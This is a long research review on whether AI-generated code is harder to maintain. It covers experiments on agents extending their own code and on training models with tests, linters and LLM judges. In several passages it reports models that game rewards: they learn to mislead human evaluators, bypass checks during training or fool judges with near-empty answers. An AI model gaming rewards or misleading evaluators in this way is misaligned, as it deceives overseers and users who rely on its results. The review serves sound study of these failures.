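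One of those people submitted 10,788 new lines for a search filter. About 90% of them were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution had the second-highest Code Health score of the first phase, which is a good reason not to rely on a score averaged over files to detect excess code.

### What the experiment could have missed

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Borg and colleagues aimed for 128 people in the second phase and got 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference (0.66 standard deviations), a 57% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), and a 17% chance of detecting a small one (0.2).

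The results are compatible with AI-assisted code saving the next developer an hour and a half or taking them an extra 38 minutes. Those 38 minutes are more than a fifth of the median time for unassisted code, and a delay of that size on every change for ten years would matter to a company. The researchers interpret their results as evidence against large effects, but as inconclusive about small and moderate ones.

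They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about which effects are likely. For code by people who habitually used AI, the best estimate was that the next developer would be 12.6% faster, but the plausible range ran from 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability of any speedup was 76% with a neutral starting assumption and under 40% with a pessimistic one, so there isn't enough data to settle whether the next developer would be faster. In the same analysis, Code Health was 0.10 points higher after the second phase if a habitual AI user had written the first version. That result was more stable, but 0.10 is tiny on a ten-point scale. Code Health is also a product of the company that employs Borg.

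Much of the recorded time had little to do with the code. Participants had to set up Java, and many hadn't used it for years. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to use people's own estimates of how long they had worked. One developer in the second phase guessed that the edits took less than five minutes out of an hour and a half. If someone spends 110 minutes on setup and 30 on the code, then code that takes 50% longer to work with adds only 15 minutes to a total of 140, which would be easy to miss.

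The study randomly assigned only the second developers. Participants in the first phase worked the way they preferred, and the AI group had more Java beginners, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of developer. The Bayesian analysis adjusted for skill, but the simple comparisons above did not. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the completion times exclude anyone who gave up because the code was confusing.

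Still, this is the only one of these studies in which people had to work with the code, and it found no sign of the severe problems that some critics expect when AI-written code has to be changed.

### Why both results can be right

SWE-CI tested agents working alone. In the Echoes experiment, people decided what to keep, and some supervised the AI closely. One experienced developer compared it to working with someone "with a vast experience but lazy who sometimes gives hacky answers", and said that pointing out the bad parts was usually enough to get better code. Such supervision may remove many of the problems that an unsupervised agent would leave in the code.

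The human code in the two studies also came from different kinds of programmers. Chen and colleagues compared the models with the maintainers of established projects, who knew their own code well. Borg and colleagues compared AI-assisted volunteers with other volunteers who were new to the program.

Problems also have more time to build up over 20 rounds than over one. There is a hint of this in the Echoes data. When the second developers added the cost filter, they made an already complex function worse in 55% of the solutions based on AI-assisted code and in 31% of the others. It had no visible effect on their times, but a third developer would have inherited the result. (The developers with AI-assisted code also removed more complex functions altogether, so it isn't clear which group's code would have been better to inherit.)

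The choice of measure matters even when people are in charge. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a 2026 study that Borg and colleagues summarise, followed 806 GitHub projects around the time they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Compared with the trend in other projects, output rose sharply, but so did complexity and warnings from code checkers. The study concludes that the early gains tend to give way to a maintenance burden. But it inferred that burden from code metrics, and the Echoes experiment found little difference in effort between two sets of code whose metrics differed in several ways.

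Finally, Borg and colleagues handed on only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, whereas the agents in SWE-CI had to keep building on their own code even when they had broken it. A newer study suggests that this difference may explain much of the disagreement.

### The same change from two starting points

An agent may do badly on the tenth change in a series because of the code it wrote earlier or just because the tenth change is hard. This makes results like those of *SWE-Milestone* (2026) difficult to interpret. In that paper, the scores of 12 models fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when each task built on the last.

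*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the inherited code by having each agent make the same change twice, starting once from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects, and made this comparison for the second and third changes. The request, the model and the hidden tests were the same both times, so any consistent difference had to come from the inherited code. The study covered five agent systems, each with two models.

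Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new requests when they started from their own code. For the first change, where both runs began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The gap was much larger when success also required all the earlier tests to pass:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Later changes | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
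|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The entire loss came from cases where the agent had already broken something or left a task unfinished. When its earlier work passed the tests, its code was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This fits the Echoes result, because everyone in that experiment also started from code that passed.

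Part of the result in the first row comes from the scoring, which counted an old failure against the agent even though nobody had asked it to fix the problem and the tests were hidden from it. But agents with broken starting code also did worse on the new request itself, by 7.6 points. In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. The agent split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings. When it was then asked for a related feature, it found its own faulty logic, copied it and failed again.

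Pan and colleagues conclude that the problems agents leave for later changes are mainly broken tests, not code that is harder to maintain. They advise practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping the tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. That advice goes further than the evidence, because bad structure that causes failures would be almost undetectable in their analysis. Suppose an agent's first change works but has a confusing structure that causes the agent to fail the second change. The third change then starts from failing code, so it is counted in the first row of the table, where the problem appears to be broken tests.

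Another example from the study shows why structure can matter even when every test passes. An old library used `xrange`, which no longer exists in Python 3. The human developer defined the missing name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the function it was asked to change. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third change, other code in the file relied on the shared definition, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests for a reason unrelated to the new request. A reviewer who checked whether the name appeared elsewhere might have prevented this.

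The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical change touched 17 lines. Agents can read all of a program that size, so poor structure hinders them less than it might in a large one. Agents made the later changes, and they may not have trouble with the same things as people.

### Does tidier code help agents later?

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *SlopCodeBench* that benchmarks built on real projects, whose structure human developers chose, never make an agent deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions. In their benchmark, the agent starts with an empty folder and has to extend its own program through three to eight stages. In one problem, it has to build a code-search tool for Python files, then add support for JavaScript and C++, and eventually for three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic everywhere in the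 first stage will have a lot to undo.

None of the 15 models completed every stage of any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the 196 stages. It passed the tests of a stage's main features 66.8% of the time, so many failures involved unusual inputs or features that had worked before.

The researchers also tracked what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass,

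$$\text{mass} = \text{cyclomatic complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Imagine a program with one 36-line function of complexity 12, which has a mass of 72, and four nine-line functions of complexity 3, each with a mass of 9. Its erosion is 72 / 108, or 0.67. In one real case, an agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because it kept adding nearly identical branches for each new option.

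Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of 473 human projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the humans'. The comparison is rough because each stage of an agent's run adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human commit may change three lines in a huge one. It isn't surprising, then, that erosion changed faster per step for agents. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models weren't always better.

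High erosion is only a problem if it makes later changes harder, and one of the benchmark's side experiments offers a rough test. The researchers gave three models a prompt that listed wordy and over-engineered habits to avoid. The code became much cleaner by their measure, but the models didn't do better at extending it:

| Model | Erosion, ordinary → clean-code prompt | Stages with every test passed | The same, ignoring tests from earlier stages |
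|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

If erosion were a major cause of failure, cutting it by a third or more should have produced some improvement. GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half, yet it fully passed 11 fewer stages. But the prompt may also have done harm that hid the benefit, for instance if focusing on style made the model less careful about correctness. The figures for the ordinary prompt also come from each model's best run, which probably makes that prompt look better than it is. And eight stages may be too few for a cleaner structure to help.

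Pan and colleagues looked for a similar link in cases where agents' earlier code had passed its tests. They measured six properties of that code, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers', though with only 36 such failures, the study could have missed even a fairly strong link. Agents with simpler code were more likely to succeed on their own code where they had failed on the developers'. The clearest pattern was that an earlier change helped if it had already touched the functions that the next request needed, but a reviewer can't know in advance which functions those will be.

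## How training on approval can widen the gap between looking right and being right

Training can greatly amplify a grader's slight preference for tidy code. The model writes many programs, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. If the score partly reflects appearance, some of the model's apparent improvement will be in appearance. The harm depends on how heavily the grader weighs appearance and on whether tidier programs are generally easier or harder to change.

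### Choosing the best of sixteen programs

The simplest way to put a grader's taste to work is to have a model write several programs and keep the one with the highest score. Here is an illustration with invented quantities. Let $M$ be a program's maintainability and $C$ its surface cleanliness, both in standard deviations from the average. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the correlation between them is $r$. The grader's score is

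$$S = M + bC$$

A grader with $b = 1$ gives cleanliness as much weight as maintainability. If the model writes $n$ programs, the average maintainability of the one with the top score is

$$\frac{1+br}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2br}}\; e_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and the fraction is the correlation between the score and maintainability. When $n$ is 16, $e_n$ is about 1.77, so the winner scores about that many standard deviations above average. The correlation determines how much of that lead carries over to maintainability.

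| Weight on cleanliness ($b$) | Correlation ($r$) | Gain in maintainability | Gain in cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 1.67 |

A grader who ignores looks picks a program that is more maintainable than about 96% of the others. If the grader gives looks and maintainability equal weight ($b = 1$) and the two are uncorrelated, the chosen program is still more maintainable than 89% of the others, but only half of the rise in the score comes from maintainability. With $b = 3$, only a tenth of the rise does. Anyone who treats the whole rise as a gain in maintainability will therefore overestimate the improvement, and the error grows as the grader chooses from more programs.

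Selecting by approval lowers maintainability only if $br$ is below −1. This requires tidier programs to be less maintainable on average and the grader to give tidiness a lot of weight. If $r$ is −0.2, for example, $b$ has to be more than 5. The experiments on code smells and readability found mostly weak links between visible features and later effort or understanding, so an $r$ near zero seems a better guess than −0.5. In that case, selecting by approval would improve maintainability less than people think, but wouldn't reduce it.

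These results depend on some strong assumptions. The formula assumes that the grader values added cleanliness equally at every level, but a real reviewer may like a few comments and dislike a hundred. It also assumes that $r$ is the same for extreme programs as for ordinary ones. A few abstraction layers might make code easier to change and twenty might make it harder, so maintainability could rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger. Researchers call it over-optimization when pushing a proxy further stops improving what it stands for or makes it worse. Random grading errors would shrink every gain but wouldn't turn a gain into a loss.

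The biggest simplification is the fixed pool of programs. Training changes the model, so it may start writing programs it almost never wrote before, and the old correlation may not hold for them.

### Training on a score with a known bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on almost exactly this kind of score, though not for code. The score was an LLM judge's ordinary rating plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a planted feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four such features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

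On health questions, ordinary training raised the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings, only to 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. Early in training, answers containing self-praise had been less likely than others to be good, while the other two features had little connection with quality. These results roughly match the formula's prediction that rewarding a feature unrelated to quality slows progress, and rewarding one associated with bad answers can reverse it.

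The formula did less well on instructions, where a bonus for particular words lowered the score from 31.7 to 27.3. Answers containing those words had been slightly better at first, but that relationship may have changed once the model was using the words everywhere.

The model also started exploiting a feature sooner if that feature was associated with good answers early on. The delay ranged from 68 training steps for blessings in health answers to 478 for self-praise on the instruction task. Ordinary training already encourages good names and helpful comments, so if the same is true of code, a model might start overdoing them sooner than a feature that was useless from the start.

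### Two easy tests and ten students

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct experiment on code. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's approval. The researchers began with a seven-billion-parameter coding model trained to imitate correct solutions to APPS, a set of programming puzzles with about 34 tests each.

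The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests, defined as the two that the original model passed most often. This proxy reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

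Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the APPS tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
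| Incorrect programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, the rate at which students accepted wrong programs as correct rose by 18.3 points. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. Nine of the ten still made more mistakes on those programs. With so few evaluators, the increase in errors was only just statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain.

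The researchers also trained a version that had to pass every test to earn the reward. It became more accurate, and its wrong programs misled people much less often. That makes the weak check a more likely cause of the problem than reinforcement learning in general.

### The trained model's code was less tidy

The trained model misled people more than the original model did, even though its incorrect programs looked less clean, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the original model put the main logic in a short function called `check`, where the evaluator could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions with no helper function. Its program passed all the tests the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

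The extra feature in the formula was passing easy tests, and the reward gave no weight to how tidy the code looked. The model got better at passing those tests, which were much like the checks people make when they are short of time.

Wen and colleagues think the messier structure contributed to the errors, because students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But the trained model's programs would probably have fooled some students by passing simple tests alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tidy the same faulty programs without changing what they do, and see whether new evaluators catch more bugs.

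Graders who reward descriptive names and extra layers will probably get more of both. The experiment doesn't show whether that code would be harder to change, because it measured correctness and nobody modified the programs later.

It also gives no reason to think tidier code would fool people more. The original model's code was more clearly structured, which helped students find its mistakes, so a grader who rewards readable code might make bugs easier to catch. But that grader could still misjudge which design will be easier to maintain.

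### The dispute over the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people. They object that Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard practice, even though flaws in it made misleading answers far more likely.

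Most of the criticism concerns a separate experiment in the same paper, in which a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. The reward model wasn't given the story, and the model in training was given an extract so short that in 86–88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a reward. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the whole story, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose to over 70%.

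They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they shortened the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the difference. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation.

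Their criticism of the coding experiment is milder. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut short during training, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. The length limit might teach a model to write dense code without helper functions. That would explain the untidy programs without any link to misleading people. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the coding model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect on evaluators.

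The original researchers replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards to imitate flawed human supervision, and had never rewarded the model for deceiving people or prompted it to do so. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, though the leading labs probably have the resources to avoid them. That is a reasonable defence of studying flawed rewards, but the length limit may still have caused the denser code.

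If the version rewarded on all the tests was trained under the same limits and also stopped writing helper functions, the length limit would be the likely cause. For now, the experiment is fairly good evidence that training a model on a weak check can lead people to approve more wrong programs, but much weaker evidence that such training makes code messier.

### Weak tests that did little damage

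A better-controlled experiment on weak tests found almost no harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. In half of the runs, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other half, it had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

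Models trained with few tests received 8.4 percentage points more reward, but on new tasks scored with the larger set of tests, they did only 0.2 points worse (plausible range 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse). Rewards for wrong programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. So the weak tests inflated their reward, but the model didn't learn to exploit them more. Two other small models gave similar results.

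Wen and colleagues used a much weaker check on harder puzzles, picking only the two easiest of about 34 tests. They also measured whether people were fooled, which Zhang did not. Zhang's models also had little improvement to lose, because training raised their results on new Python tasks by only two or three points with either set of tests. Training a larger model for longer could still give a different result, and Zhang makes no claim about that.

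The kind of error in the reward matters too. Zhang cites two studies of this. Plesner and others found that random errors in up to 15% of the rewards did little harm to training. Egashira and others planted systematic errors in the rewards for arithmetic tasks, and the damage ranged from training that stalled at a lower level to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors. A grader who consistently prefers a certain style makes systematic errors, which don't average out over many programs.

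Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that giving partial credit for the share of tests passed did not reliably beat an all-or-nothing reward, because a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to a full solution.

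Agents that can use a whole project have more ways to earn a reward without doing the work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its developers added defences, agents in training sometimes bypassed the check instead of solving the task. This makes the score misleading even if the tests are good.

### When the grader is a language model

LLM judges can produce a large gap without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. The same model then judged them without running them or seeing a correct solution. For a single program, its approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. When it chose among all 16, the gap grew to about 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

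This matches the formula for a grader whose score is almost unrelated to quality, but it doesn't show that the judge favored polished code. A judge that tossed a coin for each program would do much the same, because it would nearly always approve at least one of 16. Three judges, two of them Qwen models and one from another family, all approved the same wrong programs 2.4 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, which is some evidence against pure chance. Those programs may have looked convincing, or their bugs may have been hard to spot.

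Zhou also trained models on their own verdicts about school maths problems. In one case, approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead didn't inflate approval this way, so training on the judge's approval probably caused it. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without much reasoning, and with normal reasoning the gap was only about nine points. Approval can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so a judge can overrate a model that is right 90% of the time by at most ten points. That is somewhat reassuring about the correctness of code from strong models, but it doesn't limit how far a grader can overrate the maintainability of programs that work.

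Making the judge write its own solution first helped when the judge was good enough. For a larger judge, the gap on the 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points. For the original small judge, it rose from 59 to 64 because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method is less suited to judging maintainability, since two good designs may look very different.

In an extreme case, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model whose answers shrank to empty openings such as "Solution", which its judge kept rewarding. A person would notice that at once. But judges can be good at catching some kinds of cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 detected nearly all clear attempts to game the tests on contest problems, though detection is probably harder in large projects.

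Training on an LLM judge's verdicts may not explain the invalid Python that Fetanat found. The coding model trained that way gave invalid answers 67% of the time, but a second version, trained on real tests, did so 63% of the time. In an earlier run of the same evaluation, fewer than 1% of either version's answers were invalid, so a fault in loading the models could explain the high rates just as well as the training could.

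The case does show how choosing from many attempts can hide such damage. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer on about 96% of problems for the model trained on its verdicts and 97% for the original model. When Fetanat ran the tests, at least one answer passed on 28% of problems for the trained model and 44% for the original.

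## Training models on judgments of code quality

To train a model to write better code, not just code that passes tests, developers need a quality score they can compute thousands of times. People are too slow and expensive for this. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, knowledge and money it takes. Researchers have therefore used LLM judges and linters, but neither measures how easy the code is to change later.

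### One judge for both training and grading

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train models on judgments of code quality in *CodeUltraFeedback*. They assigned each of 10,000 programming requests to one of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability or coding style. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 14, answered each request. GPT-3.5 then rated the four answers from 1 to 5 and explained its ratings.

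The judge's instructions for readability were largely about comments. Two of the four criteria concerned only comments and documentation, and none asked how easy the code would be to change. One answer scored 2 out of 5 although the judge called its code clear, because its comments were minimal. (The request had asked for an explanation of each stage, so the complaint was partly fair.)

The researchers trained CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 96,000 answers written by GPT-4. The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The researchers paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to 9,500 requests. In its standard form, DPO minimises

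$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the same probability before this stage of training, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula does not include the reason an answer was preferred, so if preferred answers tend to have more comments, the model can learn to write more comments.

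This table shows average scores out of ten from two judges, both using GPT-4's answers as a reference. The last column is the share of problems solved on the first try in HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with tests.

| Version of CodeLlama-7B | GPT-3.5's score | GPT-4's score | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| Imitation only | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
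| Imitation, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

Adding DPO after imitation raised the score GPT-3.5 gave the model by 1.25 points and the score GPT-4 gave it by 0.01, while the share of correct solutions fell by almost nine percentage points. Weyssow and colleagues note that the final model still solves more problems than the original, but that gain came from the imitation stage.

GPT-3.5 had supplied the preferences for DPO, so the model may have learned only to match GPT-3.5's preferences. If a judge overvalues long comments, it will reward them in training and then count them as an improvement in the evaluation. Using a different judge removes only the biases that the two don't share. GPT-4 wasn't fully independent either, because it had written both the answers that the model imitated and the reference answers. This may help explain why the GPT-4 score rose so much after the imitation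 stage.

GPT-3.5 could still be the better judge of readability. Two of the researchers rated 20 answers for each preference, and GPT-3.5's readability ratings were closer to theirs than GPT-4's were. But they counted scores up to two points apart as agreement, and they rated only the final model's answers, so their ratings can't show whether DPO improved anything. GPT-3.5 also gave similar ratings to HumanEval+ solutions that passed the tests and those that failed, so its ratings were unlikely to reflect the fall in correctness. The study did not have anyone try to modify the code.

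### Linters and rubrics as rewards

Later researchers put quality scores directly into reinforcement learning, usually alongside tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)t$$

where $t$ is the share of tests passed and $q$ is 1 if a code checker finds no problem and 0 otherwise. Code that didn't run scored −1. For maintainability, the checker was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python. These are notes that state, for example, that a function takes text and returns a number.

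The researchers trained models of three sizes on programming puzzles. Here are the results for the smallest and largest, as shares of 519 new puzzles:

| Reward | Small model: passes tests | Small model: passes MyPy | Large model: passes tests | Large model: passes MyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20% | 22% | 59% | 16% |
| Tests only | 25% | 17% | 67% | 15% |
| MyPy only | 4% | 100% | 56% | 94% |
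| Tests and MyPy | 31% | 96% | 67% | 92% |

Rewarding only a clean MyPy report ruined the correctness of the small model's code but did little harm to the large model's. In earlier security experiments, a model rewarded only for quality had submitted empty code or nothing but comments. When rewarded for both quality and passing tests, the large model wrote cleaner code and passed tests as often as it did when trained on tests alone.

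The gain in maintainability is less certain. MyPy catches some real faults, such as dividing text by a number, but it also reports an error when a correct function lacks an annotation. Much of the jump from 16% to 92% probably came from added annotations, which are a visible feature of the code. Annotations may well help the next developer, but the researchers measured quality with the same checker that supplied the reward, and didn't test whether the code was easier to change later.

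Other projects use general linters. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a Pylint score in its reward, along with test results and similarity to a known solution. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that includes warnings from Ruff, another Python linter. Such rewards can encourage useless additions, like the description that improves the discount function's Pylint score, and a model has many chances to find them during training.

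In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested whether gains in a linter-based score carry over to other measures. He trained two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4 with a reward for passing tests and triggering no warnings from code checkers. The trained and untrained models each wrote four programs per task and kept the one that did best on the tests and checkers, so the comparison isolates the effect of training.

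| Measure | Gemma 31B: untrained → trained | Gemma 26B: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.9 → 9.4 |
| LLM judge's score, out of 5 | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |

Warnings fell by about a third. Cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard the branches and loops are to follow, barely changed, and the judge's score also barely changed. Ratings by Kadam and a colleague showed no clear improvement from any of the methods tested. These results suggest that the models mostly learned to satisfy the checkers, though none of the measures involves changing the code later.

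Code that satisfies a checker may not satisfy a reviewer either. The system CORE revises code until the checker CodeQL accepts it. Kadam cites a user study of CORE in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that CodeQL had accepted.

Rubrics can cover things that linters miss, but recent ones often measure something other than maintainability. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) had an LLM judge choose an agent's next step from several candidates. The criteria were following a set workflow, gaining information, planning well and avoiding errors. The researchers then trained a model on only the runs that ended with passing tests. This model solved more issues than one trained on runs selected by tests alone. However, the judge graded how the agent worked rather than the code it produced, and the evaluation used separate issues, so no task built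 on the agent's earlier code.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used rubrics to reward web pages for working correctly, looking good, having a sensible layout and being pleasant to use. Models could exploit judges that only read the source code by writing longer code. A judge that opened the page in a browser and clicked through it resisted this, because extra code raises the score only if it improves the page. But a page that works perfectly can still be very hard to modify.

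Kadam's review of the wider literature suggests this gap is common. Of 124 studies that trained models for better code, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any other quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

### Training for answers that people can check

OpenAI researchers have trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check, though in school mathematics rather than code. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

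The researchers then trained two models against each other: a small "verifier" to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger "prover" to write solutions that the verifier would accept. The prover had to write correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it could learn to catch the prover's new tricks.

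In the version that worked best, the helpful prover's reward depended on $V$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch:

| Helpful prover's solution | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average ($V > 0$) | $+V$ | $-V$ |
| No more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

The first row was reversed for the sneaky prover. Under this rule, a correct solution that is hard for the verifier to follow can score worse than a wrong one, so the rule strongly favors clear solutions.

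Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people got faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax, and they think it might shrink if one model solved the problem in its own way and a second rewrote the solution for people.

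In a pilot study, researchers rewarded a model only for the verifier's approval, not for being correct, and retrained the verifier after every round. People's judgments did not improve significantly. The study had design flaws, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to expect approval alone to produce clear work.

The method needs an answer key, which school maths problems have. The researchers name judging the correctness of code as a future use, and tests could partly serve as the answer key there. For maintainability, the closest equivalent would be whether a later change to the code succeeds. A sneaky programmer could then try to write neat code that passes today's tests but makes the next change fail, and the judge could learn to spot it. This would be expensive, and code can be easy to check but still hard to change.

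### Reports of over-engineering

Developers often complain that models write more code than a task needs. In its prompting documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also warned that the model tended to over-engineer, for instance by creating extra files and adding unnecessary abstractions. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but the warning includes no measure of how often this happens.

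Measurements partly support the claim that models over-engineer code. According to Kadam, agents' code in SlopCodeBench was 2.3 times as verbose as code in the human projects used for comparison. But Kadam also cites a study of older models whose solutions were shorter but more complicated than the reference solutions. So over-engineered code isn't always longer, and the tendency may differ between short puzzles and projects that an agent keeps extending.

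It would be natural to blame judges that reward impressive-looking code, but these observations don't identify the cause. A model might add layers because:

- it learned from public code and tutorials that are full of them
- its instructions asked for robust or production-ready code
- it couldn't see enough of the project to know what already existed
- the software around it made it plan, write and review in separate steps

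Some evidence supports the last two. One study in Kadam's review tested six arrangements of analyst, coder, tester and debugger roles, using models from the same family. The arrangements fell into two groups whose code differed in complexity by 50–130%, and the more complex code was not correct more often. In another study, when the researchers didn't retrieve a project's existing code for GPT-3.5, the model reused none of the project's functions and wrote redundant new ones. Both effects can occur without any change in training.

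Even if training makes a model's answers longer, the judge may not be the cause. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method, has a bias that can lengthen answers, especially wrong ones, even when the reward comes entirely from tests. Reward models trained on people's preferences also tend to favor long answers. Kadam notes that researchers found both effects in general text and reasoning, not in studies of code quality.

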